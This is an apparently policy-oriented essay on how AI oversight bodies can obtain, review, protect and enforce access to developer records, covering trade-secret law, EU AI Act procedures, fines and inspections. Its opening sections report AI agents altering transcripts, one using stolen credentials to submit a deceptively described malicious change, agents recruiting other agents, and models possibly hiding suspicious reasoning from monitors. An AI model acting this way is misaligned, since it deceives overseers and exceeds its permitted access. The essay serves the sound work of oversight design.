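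A model's written reasoning can reveal that it suspects a test. When OpenAI's agents planned how to alter their transcripts, they mostly ignored their written reasoning, and one thought its reasoning might not be logged. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning. If a developer did train on it, perhaps by penalizing suspicious thoughts, a model might learn to leave them out. An overseer should ask how the developer used the reasoning in training before it treats a clean transcript as reassuring. It should also ask for transcripts with the full reasoning, since a summary could omit the passage where the model suspected a test.

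### Using AI to read a production

Even a small sample of transcripts can be too much for people to read. One transcript of 5 million tokens contains nearly 4 million words, which would take a person about 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A sample of 42 of that length would take more than five working years. Overseers will have to let AI do much of the reading, as the investigators at OpenAI did.

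One AI reviewer missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators had to trust much of it.

In a more worrying case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-sounding description. The AI reviewer's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Asking one AI to check another is a weak safeguard when both tend to accept the explanations of the agent they are reviewing.

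Wijk and colleagues also worried that reading the transcripts might have made their AI reviewers more inclined to side with the agents. The transcripts contain many messages urging other agents to help, and hundreds of agents joined the attack after reading such messages. An oversight body should avoid using a model that took part in the incident, and preferably any model from the same developer. It should also limit each reviewer to reading files and writing notes, with no access to the internet or to other reviewers.

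The body can measure how much its AI reviewers miss by hiding known examples in the collection. Suppose staff identify by hand 50 transcripts with falsified commands and mix them in with the rest. If the AI flags 40, it catches about 80%, with a 95% interval of 66% to 90%. The examples should include subtle cases, since a reviewer that spots a line reading "SPOOFTEST" may still miss a competent forgery. Staff should also read a random sample of the transcripts the AI passed as clean, at least around the points where an agent could have cheated.

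A person should check any finding that might lead to a penalty by reading the original passage and enough of the surrounding text to understand it. The developer should then have a chance to point out mistakes, because its engineers may recognize an ordinary software fault that looks like tampering to an outsider. This takes time, but a wrong accusation based on an AI's summary would give the developer a good reason to dispute everything else the overseer found.

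## Protecting trade secrets and sensitive material

An oversight body that has obtained a developer's documents may hold its training methods, a list of unfixed security flaws and the prompts that make a model do something dangerous. Developers often object to handing over such material because it contains trade secrets. This objection conflates whether the state may see a secret with whether it may pass the secret on. US and EU law usually let a regulator see a secret that bears on its investigation, so most serious disputes are about passing it on.

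### Pesticides, cigarettes and drug prices

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep hidden. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may have to pay if it takes one. Monsanto had to give the EPA health, safety and environmental data before it could sell a pesticide. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) explains that the result depended on what the law said when Monsanto submitted the data:

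- Before 1972, the law was silent about disclosure. Monsanto had no promise of secrecy to rely on, so disclosure was not a taking.
- From 1972 to 1978, companies could mark data as a trade secret, and the law barred the EPA from disclosing it. Disclosure could therefore be a taking.
- After 1978, the law allowed the EPA to disclose all health, safety and environmental data, while still protecting secrets such as manufacturing processes. A company that submitted data on those terms had accepted them in return for the right to sell its product.

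The EPA could demand the data throughout, and it got into constitutional trouble only over data it had promised to keep secret. The promise also limited how the agency could use the data internally. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, notes that the EPA could not use data from the middle period to approve rivals' generic products without compensating the original applicant.

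The tobacco industry won a bigger victory in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), when a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have exposed cigarette makers' formulas. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought that publication is a taking because it completely destroys a trade secret. The other thought that complete destruction is automatically a taking only for land, but he still found a taking under the usual test, which considers how much value the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the character of the government's action.

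The Ninth Circuit was less protective of drug companies. Since 2018, Oregon has made them report the costs, profits and reasons behind large price increases to a state agency. The agency publishes the reports but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By December 2023, the companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and the agency had published none of them. Their trade association, PhRMA, argued that every use of the public-interest exception would be a taking.

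The court disagreed in August 2025, reasoning that publishing part of a collection of data might leave most of its value intact and that companies in a heavily regulated industry should expect some disclosure. But PhRMA had challenged the law before the agency published anything. A company whose most valuable secret appeared on the agency's website would have a better case.

An AI developer could distinguish the ruling, because Congress has regulated drugs since 1906 and most AI laws are only a few years old. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) argues instead that a company investing in such a new industry couldn't reasonably assume that regulation would never come. The bargain in *Monsanto* fits less well when a developer uses a model only internally, since the developer isn't submitting its secrets in exchange for permission to sell anything.

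PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), one of its questions is whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever reasonably expect their secrets to be protected. In June the Court asked the federal government for its views (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026), and the request appears to be pending. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, warns in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning exposes training data, and even Coca-Cola's formula, to forced disclosure.

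### xAI's challenge in California

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is also fighting a disclosure law of its own. California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data since January 2026. The summary covers 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. The law has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law takes its property, compels it to speak and is too vague. It published a limited summary the next day.

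In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had described the industry in general terms without showing that it had a trade secret at risk. It had argued that small differences between companies' datasets matter, but never alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but the company needed to show that it was likely to win.

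Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. The law remains in force, and the appeal is only about whether to suspend it. A ruling would therefore leave the main constitutional claims undecided unless the court goes further than it has to.

xAI's compelled-speech claim may matter more to AI oversight than its property claim. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* points out that xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in free-speech law. If the court applied that test and AB 2013 failed, the publication duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would be in danger too. A ruling on trade secrets would probably threaten them less, partly because both laws exempt trade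 secrets from publication, as Hattingh notes.

### Why confidential production is on firmer ground

An owner loses a trade secret by revealing it to people who have no obligation to protect it. If the law binds officials to secrecy, a developer can give them a training method without losing the secret. Even PhRMA claimed a taking only for the publication of its members' secrets, not for reporting them to the agency.

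Confidential production is also easier to defend against a free-speech challenge. Bernal distinguished a law that makes a company address the public, such as AB 2013, from one that makes it report to the government. Reporting duties can still be challenged, and PhRMA also fought Oregon's on free-speech grounds, losing by two votes to one. The dissenting judge, Carlos Bea, objected to making companies explain their pricing decisions but accepted the duty to report facts such as prices and total sales. Judges who share Bea's view should therefore be less likely to object if an agency asks a developer for existing test results rather than a written defense of them.

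Musser suggests that legislators who may want to publish trade secrets later should not promise secrecy when they require companies to submit them. This follows from *Monsanto*, though some scholars think the government can't make a company give up its property rights as a condition of a license. Promising no secrecy at all would also give developers a good reason to resist every demand. It would be better to copy the distinction the pesticide law has drawn since 1978. An AI law could promise secrecy for weights, code and training methods, and state from the start that the oversight body may publish safety results and the facts of an incident.

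The law should also provide a way to pay a developer if publication turns out to be a taking. Massachusetts had no such system in *Philip Morris*, whereas the pesticide law sent compensation disputes to arbitration. Musser thinks arbitration makes it unlikely that a court would strike down a whole statute. But an arbitrator might value a frontier developer's methods at an enormous sum, so the oversight body should get a legal opinion before it publishes material whose publication might be a taking.

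### How the EU handles a secret

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets authorities request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. They must keep business secrets confidential, including source code, protect the data against hackers, and delete it when they no longer need it. The European Commission extended these duties to the independent experts it appoints to evaluate models. The Commission must check an expert's security before appointing them, and can dismiss anyone who doesn't maintain that security.

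Secrecy becomes harder to maintain when the Commission accuses a developer of breaking the law. The developer has a right to see the evidence, which might include a rival's documents or a cloud company's logs. Articles 8 and 9 of the Commission's implementing regulation set out what happens:

1. The Commission tells whoever supplied a document that the accused developer may get access to it. Anyone who volunteered the document is taken to have agreed.
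2. The Commission can require the supplier to justify each claim of secrecy, provide a redacted copy, and briefly describe what each redaction hides. If the supplier doesn't, the Commission can treat the material as not confidential.
3. If the Commission rejects a claim, or thinks that an overriding interest requires disclosure, the supplier has a week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision, and must wait at least another week before releasing the material.
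4. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the developer can ask for access. It receives redacted copies of every document that the findings mention.
5. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the Commission's file without redactions. They sign terms that forbid them to tell the developer what it contains, and they may have to read some of it on the Commission's premises.
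6. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them, if the harm to its supplier would outweigh its value to the defense.
7. The outside team has a week to ask for a version that the developer itself can see. Everyone can use the documents only in that case or in related cases under the AI Act.

The EU's requirement that companies justify each secrecy claim is an improvement on Oregon's system. By May 2020, drug companies in Oregon had made 4,865 such claims in 1,112 reports, or more than four per report, and adding another took little effort. In the EU, each additional claim requires its own written justification.

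However, the regulation doesn't forbid an outside expert from taking a job with the accused developer or a rival during the case or in the three years after it. The expert just has to tell the Commission and give assurances. Few people understand frontier models well enough to do this work, and they can't forget a rival's training method when they change jobs. The Commission should consider banning experts from working on the same subject for a year, though some good experts would then turn the work down.

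The test for withholding a document from the outside team is also based only on harm to the company that supplied it. Releasing a set of prompts that produces instructions for a biological weapon might barely harm that company but could harm a great many other people. Article 78 protects public security, so the Commission probably has grounds to restrict such a document, but the regulation should say so explicitly.

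The confidentiality rules in Article 9 are written for documents obtained for proceedings that the Commission has formally opened. The Commission sent its first requests before opening any proceedings, so the answers seem to depend on Article 78 for protection.

### Theft from a regulator

These duties don't prevent hacking. In 2016, hackers broke into EDGAR, the system companies use to file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Some companies had submitted practice filings containing real, unannounced results. The SEC fixed the flaw that year but learned only in August 2017 that the thieves might have traded on what they took, and it told the public the next month. In January 2019, the agency sued, alleging that traders had used the stolen results ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

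Stolen model weights would remain useful to a thief for years, whereas stolen earnings figures lose most of their value once the company announces them. The thief could run the model without the developer's monitoring, train it to ignore its safeguards and give copies to others.

If dangerous-capability results were stolen, the harm would depend on what they contained. Thieves could use a bare score mostly to identify which models are worth stealing. A prompt that defeats a safeguard stops working once the developer fixes the problem, unless the thief also has the weights. If the results include working instructions for making a pathogen, the developer can't fix the leak. An oversight body should therefore never store the results in the same place as the weights, or as an inventory showing where the developer keeps the weights.

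The SEC lost real secrets from a part of its system meant for practice. An AI overseer could make a similar mistake by letting an analyst copy a transcript to a laptop, or by sending thousands of transcripts to an outside company's AI model for review. The overseer should run its AI reviewers on its own machines wherever it can.

### Matching safeguards to the material

An oversight body can't guard every email as strictly as a weapon design, because its staff would get little done and would soon look for ways around the rules. The tiers below would reserve the strictest controls for the small amount of material that needs them.

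| Tier | Typical records | Who can see them | Where they are kept | When the copy is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Policies, sign-offs, most messages | The case team | The body's normal secure systems | After the last appeal |
| Secret | Source code, training methods, data provenance | Named staff and outside experts | An encrypted system without email or internet access | After the last appeal, or sooner if the developer preserves the original |
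| Hazardous | Dangerous-capability transcripts, unfixed vulnerabilities | A few cleared staff | Offline machines in a locked room | Once staff have written and checked the findings |
| Weights | Model weights and training snapshots | Cleared staff working in pairs | The developer's systems, by default | No copy to delete |

The oversight body should clear its staff in advance, because background checks can take months and the first records of an escape may arrive within 48 hours. Clearance only assesses a person's past, so the body also needs to log who opens each file, when, and whether they copy it. Someone outside the case team should review the logs. If a secret leaks, they will help show whether the leak came from the oversight body or the developer.

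Limits on how records are used matter within government too. If a safety investigator obtains a transcript of an AI agent breaking into a network as evidence, an intelligence agency might see it as a useful tool. The law should bar the oversight body from passing on such material for offensive use, and from using one developer's methods to help another. It should also require a separate legal decision before anyone uses the records for an unrelated investigation, which would make political misuse harder.

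Other authorities sometimes have good reason to see the records. The FTC can share what it obtains with law enforcement agencies that certify they will keep it confidential, and Article 78 allows sharing with regulators outside the EU under a suitable confidentiality agreement. However, each transfer creates another copy to protect. The FTC can't withhold its records from Congress, and a congressman once put confidential tobacco documents on the internet. For hazardous material, the overseer should normally send a summary and invite the other authority to read the original at the overseer's offices.

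Deleting files early protects secrets but can destroy evidence that a court needs later. The overseer can reduce this problem by keeping a fingerprint of each file and ordering the developer to preserve the original. If the overseer doesn't trust the developer, it can instead leave a sealed copy with a neutral custodian.

### Should the developer log the inspector?

A developer has good reason to record what outsiders do with its most valuable model, but a full log would show the developer what the inspectors suspect. The Commission can make the developer turn off such logging, but only as far as the evaluation requires.

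Turning off all logging would be dangerous. A misbehaving AI agent or a thief who stole an inspector's password could access the weights unobserved. Inspectors also couldn't prove their innocence if the model later leaked.

The best compromise is to let the developer see which approved account connected, when, and how much data left its systems, but not the inspectors' prompts or the model's replies. If the inspectors took away 10 million tokens of replies a day, at four bytes a token, that would be 40 megabytes. An alarm set at 1 gigabyte a day would never interrupt them, but someone stealing weights the size of Kimi K3's, which take up 1.56 terabytes, would need more than four years to do it without setting off the alarm.

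This arrangement works less well if inspectors need the model's internal activations. If each layer produces 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, a million tokens produce 16 gigabytes of data from a single layer. Inspectors should analyze the activations on the developer's machines and take away only the results. The independent custodian who holds the full log could then compare that log with the volume records and investigate any mismatch, without telling the developer what the inspectors had asked.

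### How much of the findings to publish

The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, argues for more openness in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It says large technology companies control what the public can learn about their AI systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. Hattingh adds that some risks become apparent only after information is public, because nobody knows in advance which detail will matter.

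Musser warns that publishing even a general description of how a developer collects its data could help someone plant harmful material for the next model to learn from. Hattingh thinks outsiders could use the same kind of information to assess how vulnerable a model is to such an attack. They could both be right, and if so, the details should go to a regulator first.

Leaving publication to developers has not worked well. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found in March that none of the leading developers had published the summary of training data that EU law had required since the previous August. They reviewed five summaries, mostly from open-source projects, and four were good enough to pass. If small teams could write these summaries, the expense can't have stopped the largest companies.

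Independent reviews of safety incidents raise the same dispute. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Developers have some good arguments for such control. They know which details would help an attacker or a rival, and they may refuse to let reviewers in if they can't protect their secrets. But they can also use that control to remove embarrassing information, and readers can't judge whether a removal was justified if they don't know about it. Developers can't credibly threaten to refuse access once an oversight body can compel it, so that body should make the final decision about what to remove.

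The body could give the developer 14 days to propose cuts to its report, with a reason for each. It would accept cuts that protect a real secret or prevent serious harm, and reject those that only spare the company embarrassment. It would then publish its conclusions, the evidence the reviewers had, and what they couldn't examine. It would also describe each cut in one line, much as the EU procedure requires companies to describe their redactions. For example, it might write that it had removed four prompts that made the model explain how to culture a pathogen. Readers couldn't check that finding themselves, so the body should let a second cleared team try to reproduce it and publish whether they succeeded.

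## Penalties and inspections

Even a developer that trusts an oversight body with its secrets may refuse a demand, or give a misleading answer, if disclosing the records would cost it more than the penalty. Regulators notice a refusal immediately, but they may never discover a false answer. Suppose hiding a test result is worth $100 million to a company, and the regulator has a one-in-five chance of catching a lie about it. To make hiding the result unprofitable on average, the fine would have to exceed $100 million for an open refusal and $500 million for a lie. Inspections matter partly because they raise the regulator's chance of catching a lie.

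### Fines for false answers

The European Commission has sometimes fined companies purely for giving it false information. Under EU merger rules, it can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for an incorrect or misleading answer, even if the company was only careless. AFP reports that the Commission fined Facebook €110 million in May 2017 over its purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook had told officials in 2014 that it would be unable to link the accounts of people who used both services.

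The European Commission's case against General Electric (GE) shows how a false answer can come to light. GE wanted to buy LM Wind Power, a maker of wind turbine blades. On 11 January 2017 it told the Commission that it had no offshore turbine in development more powerful than its 6-megawatt model. Nine days later, a customer wrote to the Commission, unprompted, about GE's plans for a new turbine, according to the Commission's *Case M.8436* (2019). GE was in fact developing and marketing a 12-megawatt model. It had given the same false answer when the Commission asked about its plans while reviewing a merger between two of GE's rivals.

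GE withdrew its application, filed a corrected one on 13 February and got approval on 20 March. The €52 million fine came two years later and did not affect the approval (Offshore Wind, 2019). GE's turnover was about €107 billion, so the Commission could have fined it more than €1 billion. It found that GE had been negligent and fined it about 0.05% of turnover. The month's delay to the merger review may have mattered more to GE than the fine.

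In 2021 the Commission fined Sigma-Aldrich, a maker of laboratory chemicals, €7.5 million for hiding an innovation project. Merck was buying the company and had to sell part of its business to win approval, and the project was closely linked to that part.

Nobody knows how many other companies have given false answers without being caught. GE's customer had seen the company's plans and had a reason to write to the Commission, but an AI model used only inside its developer has no customers who could report a false answer about it.

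### Recipients who contest jurisdiction

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, sent Twitter 31 questions about child sexual abuse material on 22 February 2023. Twitter merged into X Corp on 15 March. X replied on the deadline, 29 March, but skipped some questions and only partly answered others. The commissioner listed the gaps in a letter on 6 April, and X filled them on 5 May, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2026). The commissioner needed only a letter to get the missing information, but it arrived 37 days late.

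The commissioner fined X A$610,500 that October, according to Cosoleto's *Elon Musk's X Corp loses court challenge*. X disputed that it had to comply with a notice addressed to Twitter, but lost in October 2024 and again on appeal in July 2025, according to eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*. In May 2026 X admitted the breach and agreed to pay a penalty of A$650,000 (US$465,000 in AP's *Australian judge fines X $465,000 for online safety breach*) and A$100,000 toward the commissioner's legal costs.

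Cosoleto had mentioned possible daily fines of A$780,000, but the two sides agreed that the maximum for the whole breach was A$687,500. The judge, Michael Wheelahan, wanted a penalty that was "not simply a cost of doing business", but for a company of X's size, a penalty of A$650,000 after three years of litigation looks very much like one. The case was still useful to the commissioner because it established that a company can't escape a demand by merging with another.

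Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has had less success with 4chan, an American discussion board. In April 2025 it demanded 4chan's assessment of the risk of illegal content on its site, and later 4chan's worldwide revenue, but received neither. On 13 October it fined 4chan £20,000 for both failures, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025). Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) confirms that the daily penalty ran for the full 60 days and reached £6,000, so 4chan still hadn't complied by mid-December.

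There is no public sign that 4chan has complied since. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000 for other breaches, including never having carried out an adequate risk assessment, so the first document Ofcom demanded may not exist. 4chan has refused to pay the £520,000, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so a company can obscure its maximum fine by withholding its revenue figures. A law on AI developers should let the regulator estimate revenue if a company won't disclose it, and leave the company to prove the estimate wrong.

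4chan is not unusual among the companies Ofcom has fined. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that companies had paid only two of the 11 fines issued under the Online Safety Act. Four of the sites had blocked British users and three had changed nothing, according to a Guido Fawkes report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Dawes said that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point when "we won't be able to recover that money".

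In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Preston Byrne (2026), a lawyer for 4chan, treats this as an admission that Ofcom's powers stop at the border. He quotes an American judge's remark that enforcing a judgment against 4chan would probably mean going to court in the United States, where the company could rely on American law. The judge made the remark in passing, not as a ruling, but enforcement would still be difficult. 4chan says it has no presence or operations outside the United States, so Ofcom has nothing in Britain to seize.

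Companies with more to lose in Britain behave differently. Meta and TikTok lost a High Court challenge to Ofcom's demands for safety data on 30 October 2026 (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *Meta and Tiktok lose High Court battle against Ofcom's regulatory data demands*). Meta has also gone to court over Ofcom's use of worldwide revenue to set fines (Law360, *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*), which suggests that it does not expect to ignore them.

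The largest AI developers are far more like Meta than 4chan. It would be irrational for a developer that earned $10 billion a year in the EU to leave over a single fine of $1.5 billion. A developer that earned $500 million a year there might consider leaving. One that published its weights for anyone to download and sold nothing in Europe could probably ignore the fine.

As a last resort, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or payment companies to stop serving it. Blocking protects British users from a discussion board, but it wouldn't protect a British company from an AI agent that had escaped from a test in California. The threat of these orders would put pressure on the developer only if it also wanted to sell products in Britain.

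American politics may also make foreign regulators cautious. President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026. Tsai's post quotes Byrne on two bills in Congress that would let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders.

### What the AI Act allows

The official text, the European Commission's *Article 101*, sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the main rules, refusing a request, giving a misleading answer or refusing to give access to a model. In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, also treats each kind of refusal as grounds for a fine. Christoph, however, gives a lower maximum for refusing a request, 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million.

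The lower figure probably comes from a different part of the act. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* gives 1% or €7.5 million as the general limit on fines for misleading information and lists the fines for providers of general-purpose models separately.

Article 101 also mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to calculate the amount of a penalty. But its list of penalties the Commission may impose includes only fines. A court would be unlikely to let the Commission charge a company millions of euros a day because of that one mention, so the Commission should assume that it can't impose periodic penalty payments on providers of models.

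It does have that power over some AI *systems*, which are products built on models. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, put the AI Office in charge of systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with a few exceptions. ChatGPT seems to qualify. For these systems, the AI Office can impose periodic penalties and inspect premises. The table compares both sets of powers with those under EU antitrust law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

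| | AI Act: models | AI Act: systems under the AI Office | Antitrust | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for breaking the main rules | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Usually 3% or €15 million, and 7% or €35 million for banned practices | 10% | 6% |
| Refusing a binding request | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million | 1% | 1% |
| Misleading answer | 3% or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million | 1% | 1% |
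| Periodic penalty | None clearly granted | Up to 5% of daily turnover | Up to 5% of daily turnover | Up to 5% of daily turnover |
| Entry to premises | No | Yes, in the EU | Yes | Yes |

The act is therefore tougher than antitrust law on a developer that lies about a model, at least on paper, but weaker on one that stalls. Once it has paid a fine, the developer has little reason to answer quickly unless the Commission starts again with a new request. Before fining a developer, the Commission must also show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

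The Commission has a stronger threat in urgent cases. Under its implementing regulation, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, so it can't use this power just because an answer is late. But two weeks off the market would cost a developer that earned $10 billion a year in the EU about $385 million.

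### A developer with $50 billion of revenue

The figures below are for an imaginary developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day.

| Penalty | Amount | Time the developer takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum for a violation of California's SB 53 | $1 million | About 10 minutes |
| The share of turnover that GE paid | About $24 million | 4 hours |
| A periodic penalty of 5% of daily revenue | About $6.8 million a day | 72 minutes for each day of delay |
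| A fine of 1% | $500 million | Under 4 days |
| A fine of 3% | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| A fine of 10% | $5 billion | 5 weeks |

California's maximum fine equals ten minutes' revenue for a developer of this size, which is too little to sway a company that has decided to conceal something serious. Bad publicity or a court order might. The Commission's 3% maximum is large enough to matter, provided the Commission is willing to impose a good part of it. If it treated the developer as it treated GE, the fine would be $24 million.

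A periodic penalty would take about 219 days to reach $1.5 billion. It deters delay better than a single fine because answering sooner always saves money. The penalty should start low and rise, since a company may need a few days to find its records, and it should stop while a judge considers a serious objection. Ofcom's penalty of £100 a day did neither, and because it was limited to 60 days, 4chan could calculate exactly how much not answering would cost.

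*Article 75c* limits the periodic penalty for AI systems to 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year per day". This probably means 5% of an average day's turnover, but without clearer punctuation it could be misread as 5% of annual turnover every day, or $2.5 billion a day for this developer.

### Surprise inspections

A company that receives a letter demanding documents decides where to search and has weeks to do it. In EU antitrust cases, officials can also arrive without warning, search offices, copy files from computers and phones, and ask staff to explain what they find. They can obtain notebooks, unsent drafts and messages that the company's lawyers might not have known about. They also see how the company keeps its records, which helps them write a better demand later.

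Inspectors sometimes need to protect evidence overnight. In 2008 the European Commission fined E.ON, a German energy company, €38 million over a broken seal on a room where officials had left documents during an inspection. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages while officials were in the building. If the Commission had requested documents by letter instead, the messages would have been easier to delete, and it might never have found out.

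#### Uber's remote switch

Inspecting an office works less well if the company keeps its records elsewhere. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that managers at Uber's Montreal office alerted the San Francisco headquarters when Quebec tax investigators arrived with a warrant in 2015. Staff at headquarters remotely logged off every computer in the Montreal office, and the investigators left without the records they wanted. Uber used the same method in other countries. It defended its procedures as ordinary data security and said it cooperated with valid searches.

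An AI developer would have a better excuse for such a switch, because it may need to lock every account within minutes if someone is stealing its weights. The law should therefore allow an emergency lockout but require the company to restore the inspectors' access within, say, an hour. A longer lockout should count as obstruction and carry its own fine. Inspectors should also have a preservation order ready for the cloud company that stores the records.

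#### The AI Office's new power of entry

The AI Office's powers over AI systems are much like those of antitrust regulators. According to the text on EUR-Lex, its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records in any medium, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The AI Office can also order a company to retain data, and recover the full cost of its work from a company that broke the rules. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

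These inspections have two serious limits. Officials can enter only premises in the EU, and both OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their development in the United States. Inspectors could ask staff in a European office to open files stored in California, but the company might argue that this extends the inspection beyond the EU's borders. The inspection also has to concern the rules for AI systems. The main rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so for now the AI Office would mostly have to be investigating a banned practice or a transparency failure, such as a chatbot that doesn't tell people it is an AI.

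Officials might come across evidence about the underlying model during an inspection. The amendment lets them use what they collect for the purposes of the whole AI Act, which presumably includes the rules on models. But a court would have good reason to object if the AI Office had used a minor question about a chatbot as a pretext to search for something else.

A surprise search is also a serious intrusion, and the AI Act's safeguards are fairly weak. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the search isn't arbitrary or excessive. The judge can ask why the AI Office suspects the company, but can't demand the Office's file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the inspection is legal, and it will usually do so after the inspection is over. An independent lawyer should accompany the inspectors and set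 aside privileged or private material before anyone reads it.

### Resident inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at commercial nuclear plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two to a site. The plant gives them an office and the same access as its own employees, and it must not warn staff that an inspector is coming. Resident inspectors watch the control room, read maintenance records and attend meetings, so they can notice a repair that staff keep postponing, or a warning that everyone has learned to ignore, before there is any incident to ask about.

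At OpenAI, a resident inspector might have seen the security alert on 27 June and asked why the test was still running. The inspector could also have told colleagues which logs to preserve.

A nuclear plant is easier to watch, though, because its dangerous equipment is in one place and changes slowly, while a developer's staff may start a risky test from a laptop at home. An account that showed the inventory of models, the security alerts and the approvals for new tests would be more useful to resident inspectors than a desk in the office. Two inspectors who each worked 40 hours a week could cover less than half of the week's 168 hours, even if their shifts never overlapped. The developer's software should therefore send every serious alert to the oversight body automatically, and the resident inspectors should find out what it means.

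Resident inspectors can also miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor vessel's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining at that spot. The damage had developed over years while NRC inspectors were stationed at the plant, but the inspectors still depended on what the company told them. The operator later accepted that employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition and agreed to pay $28 million.

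The greater danger is capture, when regulators come to see things as the company does. Inspectors who eat lunch with the same engineers every day may start to accept their explanations, or hesitate to delay a release that their friends have worked on for a year. The NRC has tried to prevent this by limiting an inspector's time at one plant, normally to seven years. AI developers pose a further problem because they can offer an inspector a job at several times a government salary.

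An oversight body could move its residents every two years, give them a one-year job ban like the one suggested for outside experts, and occasionally send a team from headquarters that doesn't know the developer's staff. But frequent moves waste residents' experience and carry one developer's secrets to the next. Engineers may also say less in meetings when an official is in the room. The case for residents is therefore strongest at the few companies that run the most capable models internally.

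### Enough staff to use the powers

Placing two resident inspectors at each of five developers would take a quarter of the 40 or so safety staff that the AI Office had before its powers took effect. A surprise inspection with 20 officials would take half, and the material they copied would then have to be read. National authorities and outside experts could help with some of this work.

Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and points out that the Digital Omnibus has given the AI Office more to do. The Omnibus also requires that the office get "adequate resources", but subject to the usual budget procedure, so it guarantees very little.

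A shortage of staff also affects which powers a regulator uses. The AI Office has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor. This is reasonable with a cooperative company and takes much less work than an investigation. But a developer that knows the office can manage only one or two serious cases at a time can prolong the dialogue for as long as it likes.

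Ofcom's case against 4chan, a fairly small company, occupied the equivalent of 0.9 to 2.6 full-time staff each month from July 2025 to March 2026, if that is what Ofcom means by "FTE staff hours". Ofcom also paid outside lawyers, and its *Freedom of Information request* (July 2026) says that it holds no figure for the total cost. A dispute with a developer that could afford hundreds of lawyers would take many more people.

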